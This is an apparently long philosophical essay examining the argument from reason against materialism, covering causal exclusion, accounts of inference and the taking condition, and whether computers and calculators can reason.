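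Moore finds two arguments for step 4 in Kim's work. The first is that if a single cause is enough, simplicity counts against positing another. The second is that no other cause is then necessary. Neither argument seems decisive. On the first, both sides already accept that Tran has a reason, rather than positing one to explain what his neurons do, and they disagree about its effects. On the second, a cause can be sufficient without being the only cause. Moore objects that if M1 also causes the belief, then P1 doesn't cause it "all by itself", so causal completeness is false. But the principle he takes from Kim requires only that there be a sufficient physical cause.

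Step 4 also threatens to rule out causes that hardly anyone wants to give up. Moore mentions a baby in a bath who cries because the water is too hot. The motion of the water molecules guarantees that the water is hot. If a more basic cause always excludes a less basic one, then the heat of the water didn't make the baby cry. Kim's defenders can fairly answer that the heat just is the motion of the molecules, so there is only one cause. But they would need similar identities for arsenic, earthquakes and everything else that has effects, and a materialist would then probably claim that mental causes are identical to physical ones too.

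Moore has a stronger objection to Johnson, who argued that Tran's reason matters because P1 guarantees it. P1 could guarantee something that has no effect. In Moore's example, Imelda has two dollars and wants to buy as many apples as she can. Apples cost fifty cents, so she buys four. The price guarantees that an apple costs less than sixty million dollars, but this isn't why she bought four. Changing Tran's reason would mean changing his neurons, but that doesn't show that the reason has an effect either. The bang of a gunshot doesn't make the bullet hole in the wall, even though without the bang there would probably have been no gunshot, and so no hole.

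A materialist therefore needs a way to tell whether Tran's reason is like the price of the apples or like the fact that they cost less than sixty million dollars.

### Changing one of Tran's premises

Step 4 is most persuasive if causing something is like pushing it, since an object that one push has already moved doesn't need another. Some philosophers instead think that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. On Barry Loewer's account, as Moore describes it, one event causes another if, in the situation most like the actual one where the first doesn't happen, the second doesn't either. Christian List and Peter Menzies add that the effect must also occur in the most similar situations where the cause does. James Woodward's interventionist account is similar. It uses the test that McCain applied to basing, whether changing X would change Y, but requires that the change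 to X not affect Y by some other route.

Suppose the store raises the price of an apple to a dollar. An apple still costs less than sixty million dollars, but Imelda now buys two. The number of apples she buys depends on the price, and her spending would not change if we replaced sixty million with fifty million.

We can do the same with Tran. Suppose he had believed that Socrates was a god, and everything else had been as similar as possible. By supervenience, a different belief requires a different brain state, so Tran would have been in some state other than P1. If his brain works in the ordinary way, this state would not have led to P2, and he would not have concluded that Socrates is mortal.

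Now suppose that the premise stays the same and the neurons change. If one sodium ion had crossed a membrane slightly later, his brain would not have been in exactly the state P1, but he would still have believed that Socrates was human and concluded that Socrates was mortal. So his conclusion depends much more on the content of his premises than on the details of his neurons.

Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, which means that it should include what the effect needed and nothing else. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. Scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at crimson too, so it is better to say that she pecked because the triangle was red. Tran's reason is related to P1 as red is to scarlet. Moore uses the same pigeon to make a different point, that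 a red triangle is also "red-or-infrared" but this isn't why Sophie pecks. He is right, because she wouldn't have pecked at an infrared triangle, so "red-or-infrared" is too broad to be proportional.

The test also separates the two jurors. If we took away the evidence that the defendant is innocent, the first juror would change her mind, but the second would keep his belief unless his horoscope also changed. Both beliefs have complete physical causes. They differ in what they depend on, and a materialist can accept that difference without adding anything non-physical.

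Kim objected to counterfactual accounts of causation with the example of a gunshot. The hole in the wall seems to depend on the bang, but the bang didn't cause it. An interventionist can answer that we should test whether the bang is a cause by changing it without changing the shot. If we fit a silencer, the hole still appears, so the bang fails the test.

Tran's belief has no equivalent of a silencer, because any change to M1 is also a change to P1. A critic can therefore say that the change to P1 produced the whole effect, just as we wouldn't trust a drug trial if everyone who took the drug had also taken another one. Woodward's answer is, roughly, that we have to hold other things fixed only if they can vary independently of the cause we are testing. Two drugs can vary independently, so a trial has to separate them. But bathwater can't get hotter while its molecules stay at the same speed,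 so we don't have to hold their speed fixed to test whether hot water makes babies cry. Since M1 can't change without P1 changing too, P1 isn't a rival cause in the way that a second drug is.

This answer won't satisfy people who think of causes as pushes, and Moore says that a new theory of causation doesn't straightforwardly remove the problem. He objects that List and Menzies can count the reason as a cause only by denying that P1 is one. If P1 had been absent, some slightly different brain state would probably have carried the same belief, and Tran would have reached the same conclusion, so on their account P1 did not cause it. A physicalist can accept this awkward-sounding result, because P1 is still *sufficient* for P2, and causal completeness requires no more than that. The materialist does have to distinguish what ensures an effect from what the effect depends on, and to say that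 basing a belief on a reason is a matter of dependence. This is a substantive commitment, though the example of the jurors gives it some support.

Moore also thinks that the non-reductive view makes Tran's good reasoning an amazing coincidence. If P1 settles what Tran concludes, he would have reached his conclusion even if P1 had come with the beliefs that mice like cheese and pineapples are sweet. A materialist will say that P1 can't come with those beliefs, because it guarantees the ones about Socrates. Moore is aware of this and appeals to an impossible world where P1 produces the wrong belief. It isn't clear how much we should trust our judgment about such a world. If we suppose that P1 has lost its connection to one belief, we could just as well suppose that P2 has lost its connection to another.

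A better question is why P1 comes with a belief that supports the conclusion, when it could apparently have come with any of billions of others. Many materialists would answer that a state counts as the belief that Socrates is human partly because it leads to conclusions like this one. A brain state that made Tran draw conclusions about Socrates and had no effect on his opinions about mice would be an unlikely candidate for a belief about mice. If that is correct, there is no coincidence to explain, but this answer needs a workable physical account of content.

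### Two explanations of one belief

The dual process reply also applies to explanations. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Taliaferro's starting point, Socrates is in prison on the day of his execution. He complains about people who would explain why he is sitting there by describing his bones and sinews, without mentioning that he had decided it was best to stay and accept his sentence. Anyone who accepts Anscombe's point about the senses of "because" will say that both explanations can be correct, whatever the relation between Socrates's decision and his brain.

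Kim once proposed that an event can't have more than one complete and *independent* explanation. Johnson noticed that this doesn't harm his view, because he holds that the explanation by reasons depends on the explanation by neurons. Moore would delete "independent". He points out that Kim himself came to regard a similar allowance for dependent causes as "a gimmick with no meaning". Moore also appeals to simplicity. Imelda's two dollars already explain her purchase, so if her grandchild added that she had either two dollars or some sum below sixty million, we wouldn't need the addition.

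Moore admits that people often have good reason to give several explanations of one event. A chemist might be satisfied to hear that the average energy of the molecules in the bath had passed a certain level, while other people need to hear that the water was too hot. He claims only that we *could* leave out the second explanation, which is much too weak to support the argument from reason. The baby still cried because the water was too hot, even if we leave that fact out. Likewise, Tran may still have believed his conclusion because of his reasons, even if we can explain his belief without mentioning them.

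The physicalist David Papineau, whom Taliaferro quotes, similarly thinks that we don't need psychological explanations. He is happy to say that his arm rose because he wanted to lift it, but thinks that another explanation that doesn't mention wanting will always be available. Taliaferro finds it curious to call a psychological explanation acceptable but not needed. It is less curious if "not needed" means only that someone could predict the arm's movement without it.

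A better objection, from Moore, is that knowledge requires beliefs to rest *causally* on reasons. Anyone who relies on there being two explanations has to say what makes the explanation by evidence true of the first juror and false of the one with the horoscope. Distinguishing the two kinds of explanation doesn't answer this. If the answer is that the evidence made a difference to her belief and not to his, the reply depends on the account of causes that List, Menzies and Woodward offer. If the answer isn't causal, the reply needs a non-causal account of basing.

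Taliaferro makes a related point against Anscombe. The number 6 is the smallest perfect number, the smallest number equal to the sum of its divisors other than itself (1, 2 and 3). If someone works this out and says "6", Taliaferro argues, his reasoning is the causal explanation of his answer, so a causal account that omits the reasoning leaves out the central part. This is a good objection to Anscombe's claim that a man's thought can be rational "whatever causal statements we make about him". But a materialist who thinks the reasoning was one of the causes can accept the whole argument.

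### What has to do the causing

Taliaferro denies that materialists can account for this reasoning, and his exchange with van Inwagen shows what disagreement remains. In 2024 van Inwagen objected to Hasker's version of the argument on the grounds that a principle of rationality, such as modus ponens, is an abstract object, and abstract objects don't influence things. Taliaferro is willing to grant this, but he says the influence comes from a person's *grasping* that one thing follows from another.

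That seems right, but it helps the materialist. According to premise 5 of the numbered argument, the fact that premises support a conclusion is not physical, and in Van Dyk's version this fact has to help cause the belief. If it is enough for Tran to grasp that the premises support the conclusion, the materialist needs only a mental event with effects. He can say that this event is a brain event, or that it is distinct from the brain event that guarantees it but still affects what Tran believes.

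Taliaferro thinks that grasping an entailment is not a brain process, and he bases this view on what reasoning is like for the person doing it. He admits that this won't persuade philosophers who distrust such experience. He also allows that someone might develop a form of naturalism in which persons who reason emerge from nature, provided that their reasoning can't be reduced to non-mental processes.

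Kistler would reject that condition. A ruby is red although its components, aluminium, oxygen and chromium, are not. He argues that physicists can explain such a property without showing that it isn't real, and he thinks people's mental properties are also both real and reducible. How reasoning feels can hardly settle which of them is right. Someone may find it evident that she believed a theorem because she grasped the proof, but she can't learn from this what the grasping consists of, just as she can't learn that a ruby contains chromium by looking at it.

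On the most defensible version of the dual process reply, reasons cause beliefs by making a difference to them. This version works whether Tran's reason is identical with P1 or distinct from it, and it supplies the causal connection that is missing if we only distinguish two explanations. It assumes that brain states have contents and that a belief is based on whatever it depends on in the relevant way. It also makes the empirical assumption that a person's conclusions change when the content of his premises changes. This will be false for some people and some beliefs, as it is for the juror with the horoscope.

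A person's belief may be unjustified even if he would not have held it without his premises. Lacy, who used a rule that permits any conclusion from any two premises, would probably not have believed that the Spurs would win if he had had no premises. But if his premises were instead that the Spurs are from San Antonio and that today is Tuesday, his rule would still let him conclude that they will win, while Ponens, who uses modus ponens, could not draw that conclusion. So a materialist can vary the premises more widely and ask whether someone's conclusions change with how well his premises support them. If they do, there is a sense in which he believes his conclusion because the premises support it, and the materialist can say that premise 3 requires nothing more.

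## Must a reasoner see that the conclusion follows?

Hasker would not be satisfied if Tran's conclusions merely changed with how well his premises supported them. In a textbook passage that *a brainy argument against determinism (and also materialism)* (2019) reproduces, Hasker writes that "rational thinking must be guided by rational insight", by which he means seeing that the evidence supports the conclusion. In 1973 he asked how anyone could be rationally justified in a belief that they would hold whether or not they knew of any evidence for it.

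Hasker called his argument conclusive only with qualifications. According to *Expanding William Hasker's Transcendental Refutation of Determinism*, one qualification is that the argument rests on a specific conception of rationality. That conception appears in premise 3 of the numbered argument, the requirement that a person hold a belief at least partly because the premises support it.

### Logical relations and luck

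Van Dyk defends Hasker's requirement by comparing seeing a logical relation with seeing a horse. A horse or a blow to the head may give someone the experience of seeing a horse in a field. He really perceives a horse only if a horse caused the experience. If the blow caused it and a horse happens to be there anyway, his belief is true by luck.

Suppose that Tran believes his premises, correctly believes that his conclusion follows from them, and believes the conclusion for that reason. Van Dyk thinks Tran could still be unjustified. If the fact that the conclusion follows had nothing to do with why Tran thinks it follows, he is like the man who was hit on the head. Van Dyk's argument doesn't need this to hold for every inference, as long as logical relations must be *able* to cause some of our beliefs about what follows from what. If they never could, he says, our whole ability to reason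 would lead us to the truth only by luck.

He then argues that the narrow form of materialism he attacks doesn't allow this. On that view, the complete causal explanation of any event includes only particles and the laws that govern them. A logical relation could be part of the explanation only if it were identical with or reducible to something physical. But it holds between abstract things and in every possible world, while an arrangement of particles exists at a particular time in this one. Van Dyk thinks the argument from reason is strongest here. A materialist can say that Tran's *belief* is a brain state, but it is much harder to say that an entailment is one.

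The weak point is the claim about luck. An astronomer who correctly predicts next year's eclipse isn't lucky, even though the eclipse can't have caused her belief. A defender of Van Dyk could answer that her belief and the eclipse have a common cause in the earlier positions of the Sun and Moon, whereas logical relations have no causes. This difference is real, so the materialist must explain in some other way why people's sense of what follows so often matches what does follow. He might appeal to the way children learn language, the correction of mistakes, or evolution. Whether such an explanation would show that people are justified, or only that they are usually right, depends partly on whether reliabilism is true. But the example does show that a belief can be true without luck even if the fact it is about did not cause it.

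### Can an abstract relation cause anything?

Van Dyk's requirement also seems to be a problem for non-materialists. Logical relations are not in space or time and have no desires or intentions, so it is hard to see how they could affect any kind of mind.

Lewis rejected the idea that logic works on us directly, as a force does, because we would then draw every conclusion that follows from anything we think, and we often draw none. Van Dyk finds this reason unconvincing, since something about the circumstances might determine which conclusions we draw. He prefers an argument from fallacies. If the laws of logic were causal laws, nobody could break them, and we would have to add "laws of fallacy" to explain why people reason badly.

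Van Dyk himself thinks that a logical relation affects beliefs through a conscious agent who has a language, not mechanically. The agent grasps the relation and then chooses to change her beliefs in light of it. For example, understanding "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" enables a person to see that Socrates must be mortal. If someone asserted both claims and denied the conclusion, we would suspect that he had misunderstood the words. An agent can also go wrong through inattention or because she is unwilling to give up a cherished belief. Van Dyk thinks that such an agent must be either a separate substance or something that emerges from matter with powers of its own. He admits that this is only a bare outline.

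Goetz (2022), in *Some Musings About William Hasker's Philosophy of Mind*, also opposes physicalism, but he denies that inference involves choice. He says that once he is aware that all of Hasker's books are interesting and that *The Emergent Self* is one of them, he can't help believing that it is interesting, unless he loses consciousness or a loud explosion interrupts him. Goetz therefore thinks that reasoning happens to us, and that awareness of the premises causes awareness of the conclusion. This seems right for easy inferences. Van Dyk says that he isn't claiming we have full control over our beliefs, and that we may only choose what to attend to and how carefully. But if that is all we choose, the final step from premises to conclusion might be ordinary causation.

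In Van Dyk's account, the horse acts on the person who sees it, but a logical relation doesn't act on the person who reasons, who grasps it by understanding some sentences. If an agent can grasp a relation this way and not be right only by luck, a materialist can fairly ask why a brain couldn't do the same.

Noa Latham, a philosopher who guided Van Dyk's thesis, made a similar objection. If understanding the propositions is all it takes for logical relations to play their part, then a materialist who can explain understanding has answered the argument. If he can't explain it, the problem is about understanding, and we could leave reasoning out of it. Van Dyk replies that on the view he attacks, understanding could never have effects *as* understanding, because only the particles cause anything. He accepts that the same goes for everything above the level of particles, so that if you dent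 your neighbour's car door and he swears at you, the dent doesn't really explain the swearing. His reply therefore assumes that physical causes exclude all others, and a materialist who thinks causes are whatever makes a difference to their effects has good reason to reject that assumption.

### Parsons and the aria

Keith Parsons, who has been arguing with Reppert for some forty years, agrees in *Can Brains Think?* that the laws of logic have no effects, but he doesn't think this matters. He compares thinking to singing. An aria is an abstract pattern that many performances can share. When Renée Fleming sings one, she uses her lungs, diaphragm and larynx, and nobody thinks the performance involves anything nonphysical. In the same way, Parsons says, Einstein used his brain to think that E = mc².

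The same goes for logic. Modus tollens is the rule that leads from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Parsons draws the conclusion because he *recognizes* that the rule is valid, not because the rule itself compels him. He takes this recognition to be a physical act with physical effects.

Taliaferro also thought that the influence comes from a person's grasp of the relation, but Parsons holds that this grasp is physical. Van Dyk would answer that a brain might have this sense of recognition whether or not the rule was valid. The comparison with the aria helps meet this objection. The aria doesn't push any air, but it is no accident that Fleming sings the right notes, because she learned the piece and practised it until she stopped making mistakes. Parsons doesn't give a similar account of how brains come to get logic right, or explain what makes a brain event the recognition of one rule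 rather than another. He has shown that our grasp of logic could be physical even if logic is abstract, but not that our grasp of it actually is.

### The taking condition

Van Dyk's requirement is about when an inference justifies a belief. Many philosophers who don't object to materialism accept a related claim about what an inference *is*. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, said that to infer is to make a judgment because we are aware that other truths justify it. But people also infer from false premises, and from premises that don't support their conclusion, so Paul Boghossian (2014) weakened the claim. On his version, called the taking condition, a person who infers must *take* his premises to support his conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that.

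One of Van Dyk's examples shows why we might require a reasoner to see that the conclusion follows. Mary hears that her father once owed John money. This brings back a repressed memory of John demanding the money and her father killing him, and she comes to believe that her father killed John. One belief caused the other, and with enough background information the debt might even be evidence of the killing. But Mary remembered the killing rather than inferring it. She seems to lack any thought that the debt supports her conclusion.

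In another of his examples, Frank makes the faulty inference from wet sidewalks to rain. Larry tells him that this is a fallacy. Frank agrees but still insists that it must be raining, and when Larry asks why, Frank repeats the argument. Frank is very hard to make sense of, and the taking condition explains why, since he seems to be making an inference while denying that his premises support its conclusion.

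Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, connects the condition with responsibility. If someone makes a bad inference, we can criticise her for being hasty or biased. If she misreads the expression on a friend's face, her mistake is more like falling for an optical illusion. Valaris thinks this is because an inference reflects her own view of what the evidence shows, while her immediate impression of a face does not.

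Valaris argues that a "taking" must be a state that can itself be justified or unjustified, and the most obvious such state is a belief. He gives the example of Tom, who believes that certain spots on the face are the mark of a demon and that anyone who has them will soon die. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of advanced disease, so Tom is correct to take them as evidence that Bob will soon die. But his conclusion is unjustified, because he has no good reason to take them that way.

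### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, saw the problem with this in 1895. We can restate Tran's inference as a case of modus ponens:

1. If Socrates is human, then he is mortal.
2. Socrates is human.
3. So Socrates is mortal.

Suppose that before Tran can reach line 3, he must also believe that lines 1 and 2 support it. That gives him another premise:

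- A: If 1 and 2 are true, then Socrates is mortal.

He now has three premises. But if nobody can infer anything without believing that his premises support the conclusion, Tran must believe this about all three:

- B: If 1, 2 and A are true, then Socrates is mortal.

He now has four premises, and he needs a further belief that the conclusion follows from all four. However many such beliefs he adds, he needs another before he may conclude that Socrates is mortal.

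Replacing the extra premise with a rule doesn't help. Valaris considers the rule that if you may rationally believe both "p" and "if p, then q", you may rationally believe "q". This rule is general, so Tran has to apply it to the argument about Socrates. He would reason that if he may believe 1 and 2, he may believe 3; he may believe 1 and 2; so he may believe 3. But that is another use of modus ponens, which the rule was supposed to explain.

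A similar regress arises for justification. If Tran's belief that his premises support his conclusion is to help justify the inference, that belief must itself be justified. If only another inference could justify it, he would have to be justified in making infinitely many inferences before he made his first. To avoid this, Boghossian later suggested that a taking is an *intuition*, a conscious impression that the conclusion follows. An intuition can justify a belief without needing justification itself.

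Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that this doesn't get rid of Carroll's problem. Tran still has to combine his intuition with his premises to reach the conclusion, and that looks like an inference. Boghossian answers with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. The player doesn't have to reason before he acts on this intention. Smithies replies that the player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left. His belief and his conditional intention together produce a new intention, and this has the form of an inference, however fast it happens. Tom is also a problem for Boghossian, since it surely *seems* to Tom that the spots are evidence of death.

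None of this favours any particular view of what minds are made of, because an immaterial soul that needed a further premise for every step would be as unable to reach a conclusion as a brain that did. Any thinker must at some point draw a conclusion from what he already accepts without another premise that licenses the step. So if reasoners do see that their conclusions follow, seeing this can't always consist in holding an extra belief beforehand.

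### Inference without taking

Smithies would drop the condition. He thinks that inferring a conclusion consists in your belief in it depending causally, in the right way, on your belief in the premises, and that you don't also have to represent the premises as supporting it. Suppose you know that your friend cancels bike rides when it rains, and you hear that it will rain tomorrow. You can realise that the ride is off without thinking about whether one claim supports the other. You may not even think consciously about your friend's habits. You could go to bed wondering whether she will cancel and wake up knowing that she will.

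He also gives the example of a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She knows that her father is home, and it is hard to see how she could know this except by inference. But she probably has no concept of one thing supporting another. Smithies makes a similar point about a dog that grabs a ball to play when it hears who is at the door.

Boghossian objects that we hold people responsible for their reasoning, which we don't do with toddlers and dogs. Smithies answers that we don't hold toddlers responsible for their actions either, and they still act for reasons. Perhaps responsibility requires an ability to reflect on one's reasons, and inference doesn't. This seems right, and it bears on Van Dyk's view that an inference can't justify a belief unless the person believes that the premises support the conclusion. If the toddler knows by inference that her father is home, this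 requirement is too strong.

But Smithies doesn't say what makes causal dependence the "right" kind, and we need to know that to explain what is wrong with Lacy's reasoning, which used a rule that permits any conclusion from any premises. In *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Melis (2026) gives a more realistic version of the case, adapted from Errol Lord. Sam, who hates Real Madrid, hears that Barcelona won and infers that Real lost. Barcelona's win is a good reason to believe this, because the two teams were playing each other that day. But Sam would have concluded that Real had lost from almost any premise.

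Lord and Ralph Wedgwood explain what is wrong with such cases by looking at a person's *dispositions*, the ways she tends to form and revise her beliefs. In the version Melis draws from their work, someone who infers properly would have based her conclusion on the premises only if they reasonably supported it, and she would give up the conclusion if she later had reason to reject a premise. "Reasonably" leaves room for honest mistakes. Sam fails this test, although she has made no mistake on this occasion.

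Valaris thinks mere dispositions leave out the reasoner's point of view. If Tran tends to reason in line with modus ponens, we can still ask why he does, and Valaris wants an answer that shows why doing so is rational from Tran's point of view. Melis partly agrees. He thinks inference feels like something we do, and he wants to keep the taking condition in a form that doesn't require reflection, so that animals could meet it too.

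His main example of animal reasoning is an experiment that Josep Call ran with great apes in 2004. An ape saw two empty cups. The experimenter hid a reward in one of them behind a screen, so that the ape couldn't see which, then removed the screen and showed that one cup was empty. Many apes immediately chose the other cup without checking it. This looks like reasoning from "it is in one or the other" and "it isn't in this one", although the apes might have updated a mental picture instead.

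Melis suggests that such animals, and people too, rely on *epistemic feelings*, feelings of being right or unsure. In one kind of experiment, humans and other animals learned to tell dense patterns of pixels from sparse ones. They earned a reward for a correct answer and lost time for a wrong one. When the researchers added a button for skipping a trial, the subjects used it mostly for borderline patterns. They apparently had some sense of how sure they were, perhaps without having any thoughts about their own thoughts. Melis proposes that considering some premises can similarly produce a tendency to draw the conclusion, along with a feeling that the step is a good one. A strong feeling encourages us to go ahead, and a weak one makes us hesitate. Since the feeling isn't a belief or any other attitude to a proposition, it doesn't add a premise, and so Carroll's regress doesn't start.

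Melis cites Valerie Thompson and colleagues (2011), who found that people's feelings of rightness matched how plausible a conclusion was better than whether it followed. On some problems, people judged validity no better when the researchers told them to take their time and think about it. Melis replies that the participants may not have understood what "valid" meant, and that feelings can improve with practice. But the finding is also awkward for Hasker, because if people can feel sure that a conclusion follows when it doesn't, then the experience of seeing that it follows can't be what makes their reasoning good.

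### What a brain would have to do

Smithies's account requires the least of the materialist. On this account, a brain can make inferences if brain states can be beliefs and one of them can cause another because of what it is about. The dispositional accounts require more, but nothing obviously beyond a physical system. Whether Sam would have reached the same conclusion from other premises depends on how her brain would respond to other inputs. These accounts also give some support to the materialist's undemanding reading of premise 3.

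Melis's account adds a signal that rises when a step comes easily and falls when it doesn't. A brain could clearly have such a signal and act on it. Explaining why the signal should *feel* like anything is harder, and a materialist faces the same question about Boghossian's intuitions. But this is the general problem of explaining consciousness, which is equally hard in the case of pain.

Valaris's view gives materialists more to explain. If Tom's inference is bad because he was wrong to take the spots as evidence, then something in Tom must be open to criticism as reasoning. A list of his dispositions might include the fault without showing why it is a fault. Materialists must therefore explain how a physical state can be assessed as rational or irrational, and the argument from reason remains a serious challenge until they do.

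Van Dyk's strictest requirement is that the logical relation itself must cause the belief that it holds. This is the only one of his requirements that no purely physical system could meet. If he is right that good reasoning requires this, the numbered argument succeeds. But he hasn't shown how an immaterial mind could meet the requirement either, because in his own account the logical relation doesn't act on the reasoner. Anyone who thinks we sometimes reason well therefore has grounds to doubt that good reasoning requires it.

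## Do reasoning machines answer the argument?

Many materialists think an ordinary computer is a counterexample to the argument from reason. Everything a computer does has a sufficient physical cause, and hardly anyone thinks it has a soul. But if we give it the premises that Socrates is human and all humans are mortal, it can derive that he is mortal. So physical causes apparently don't stop a system from following logic. Defenders of the argument reply that computers follow logic only because people built them to.

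### Shapes and meanings

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes marks on a long tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it writes and where it moves next. Turing argued that such a machine could do any calculation that a person could do with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. The machine has to respond differently to a "1" and a "0", but it doesn't have to know that they stand for numbers.

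The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied this idea to the mind in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He proposed that much of our thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain. Each symbol has a meaning and a "shape", which can be any physical property that other parts of the brain respond to, such as a pattern of neural firing. Causes act on the shapes, but if the rules for handling the shapes are good, the symbols will follow one another in a way that makes logical sense given their meanings.

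John Haugeland put this in a slogan: if you take care of the syntax (the shapes and the rules for them), the semantics (the meanings) will take care of itself. Daniel Dennett called the brain a "syntactic engine" because its parts can respond only to shapes. He thought nothing physical could respond to meanings directly, but that a well-organised brain could behave almost as if it did.

This can work because the validity of many arguments depends only on their form. We can tell that "if A then B" and "A" lead to "B" without knowing what A and B are. Logicians call a rule *sound* if it never leads from truths to a falsehood.

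### A circuit that follows modus ponens

We can build a very small example from a battery, a lamp and two switches wired in series, so that the lamp lights only if both switches are closed. One switch stands for "If Socrates is human, then he is mortal" and the other for "Socrates is human". We close a switch if we accept its sentence. If the lamp lights, we conclude that Socrates is mortal. Engineers call this circuit an AND gate, and here it applies modus ponens.

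To check that it is sound, suppose we accept exactly the true sentences. Logicians count "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, which leaves four possibilities. The last column of the table is for a different circuit, in which the switches are on separate branches of the wire, so closing either one lights the lamp.

| Socrates is human | Socrates is mortal | If human, then mortal | Lamp, switches in line | Lamp, switches side by side |
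| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | true | on | on |
| true | false | false | off | on |
| false | true | true | off | on |
| false | false | true | off | on |

With the switches in series, the lamp lights only in the first row, where Socrates is mortal. So if both premises are true, the conclusion is true. Socrates may still be mortal when the lamp is unlit. In the third row he is mortal but not human, as he would be if he were a dog. If we close a switch for a false premise, the lamp may light even though the conclusion is false, because a sound rule guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true.

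With the switches side by side, the lamp lights in every row, including two in which Socrates isn't mortal. This circuit is about as unreliable as Lacy's rule, which permits any conclusion from any two premises. Both circuits obey the same laws of electricity, so whether a circuit preserves truth also depends on how we arrange the switches.

The lamp can handle only one argument, but a short program can apply modus ponens to any sentences we like:

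```
for each sentence on the list of the form "if X then Y":
    if X is also on the list:
        add Y to the list
```

A computer runs this program by comparing strings of characters. It checks whether the characters between "if" and "then" match another line on the list by their shape, so it would work just as well with nonsense words. If every sentence on the list is true at the start, every sentence the program adds will be true too, for the reason shown in the table.

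The program also avoids Lewis Carroll's regress, in which Tran needs a further premise before every step. The list doesn't need a sentence saying that Y follows from the other two, because the rule is in the instructions. Adding the rule to the list would achieve nothing unless some instruction applied it.

### Which premise is at stake

Hasker thought that the principles of sound inference would be "inoperative" in a purely physical brain, but the circuit shows that they need not conflict with the laws of physics. Those laws determine what the circuit does, but someone can design it so that its output is what the principles recommend.

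The circuit is more of a threat to premise 4 of the numbered argument than to premise 5. It doesn't directly refute premise 5, because it doesn't turn the support that premises give to a conclusion into a physical thing. Premise 4 says that only physical things help to explain an event that has a sufficient physical cause. The current explains why the lamp lit on one occasion. But the lamp never lights when the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and a good explanation for this is that someone put the switches in line because that arrangement preserves truth. The logical fact therefore helps to explain what the lamp does by helping to explain the wiring.

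But this answer mentions "someone", and the defender of the argument will want to know how that person recognised the logical fact.

### Is the rationality only borrowed?

Reppert's blog post *The computer objection* (2007) quotes Hasker's reply. Hasker says that computers work as they do because people with rational insight built them, so a computer merely extends the rationality of those who design and use it. He compares it to a television, which shows the news but isn't its source.

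Reppert's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He says that physical causes alone produced this victory only if the people who programmed Deep Blue, including the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, are themselves entirely physical. Assuming that they are would beg the question.

Some naturalists accept this. Internet Infidels' *Causes and Reasons* (2024) agrees that people with conscious purposes made our computers. The essay says that if we already assume naturalism, we don't need computers to argue for it, and if we don't, a computer's workings may have an indirect explanation from outside nature.

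I think this is too large a concession. Under premise 4, a sufficient physical cause leaves no room for any non-physical explanation, wherever the physical system came from. Deep Blue's circuits would have produced the same moves from the same position even if its programmers had been absent during the game. If the machine's physical causes are complete and logic still matters to what it does, then premise 4 is false, even if an immaterial soul designed the machine.

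Richard Carrier makes a similar point in *Critical Review of Victor Reppert's Defense of the Argument from Reason* (2004), also published by Internet Infidels. He separates how an ability arose from what it consists in. One of his examples comes from Dennett, who described a robot, Shakey, that could work out from incomplete data whether an object was a box or a ramp. People built Shakey, but nobody told it which objects were boxes. Carrier concludes that Shakey's ability was completely physical, whatever its origin.

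The comparison with a television also seems wrong. A television receives its news from outside while it is running, but a calculator doesn't receive its answers from the people who made it. They may never have worked out the sum it is doing, and they need not have planned everything it can do. The computer scientist William Rapaport pointed out in 1991 that on many calculators you could raise a number to a power by pressing "×" once and then "=" repeatedly, which the instructions often didn't mention.

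A defender can still say that only a mind could have produced the right arrangement. If so, our brains would need a designer just as our computers do. Carrier answers that natural selection could have produced it, because animals that draw correct inferences tend to survive. A pigeon can learn that a certain symbol means food, and no engineer wired its brain. He distinguishes this natural ability from formal logic, which he regards as a technology that the Greeks developed by studying how they already used language. On this view, evolution had to give us only a rough ability to reason, which people then improved.

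If Carrier is right, evolution takes the place of the "someone" who put the switches in line. Brains that led from truths to truths survived more often, which helps explain why we have them, although nobody needed to see the logical fact beforehand. This also partly answers Van Dyk's worry that our sense of what follows from what would be right only by luck. Carrier is too quick to treat it as obvious that selection favours true beliefs, but he is right that a defender who relies on doubts about this has changed the subject from whether physical things can reason to whether unguided nature would have produced physical things that do.

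### Does a pocket calculator think?

Reppert also objects that the symbols in a computer have no meaning for the computer. He imagines two chess computers that appear by magic in the Gobi desert, in a world without chess. They go through the same physical states as two programs that once played each other in our world. Reppert says they would not be playing chess, because no people would be around to make those states into a game. This objection is more serious than the one about designers. The table shows that our circuit preserves truth only if the switches and the lamp stand for certain sentences, and we decided what they stood for.

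The philosopher Larry Hauser defended even very simple machines against objections of this kind. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, gives a short argument about his calculator, which he calls Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people accept the premises when they aren't thinking about the conclusion. Hauser considers whether Cal might lack consciousness, autonomy, meaning or the unity of a mind with many abilities. He insists that we apply any test to people as well as to machines. If thinking requires consciousness, for example, we would have to doubt whether other people think, since we can't observe their consciousness either. This reply is weak because other people resemble us in many ways that Cal doesn't, which gives us some reason to believe they are conscious.

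Hauser's reply about meaning is better. Fred Dretske had argued that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it because the things they stand for don't cause them, whereas real dogs have caused many of our thoughts about dogs. Hauser answers that someone blind from birth can still use the word "red" to talk about red. And numbers don't cause anything, so they don't seem able to cause our thoughts about them. Perhaps a person has to be able to count things to mean two by "2", but a person cut off from all outside sensation could count her own breaths, and Hauser says that Cal can count key presses.

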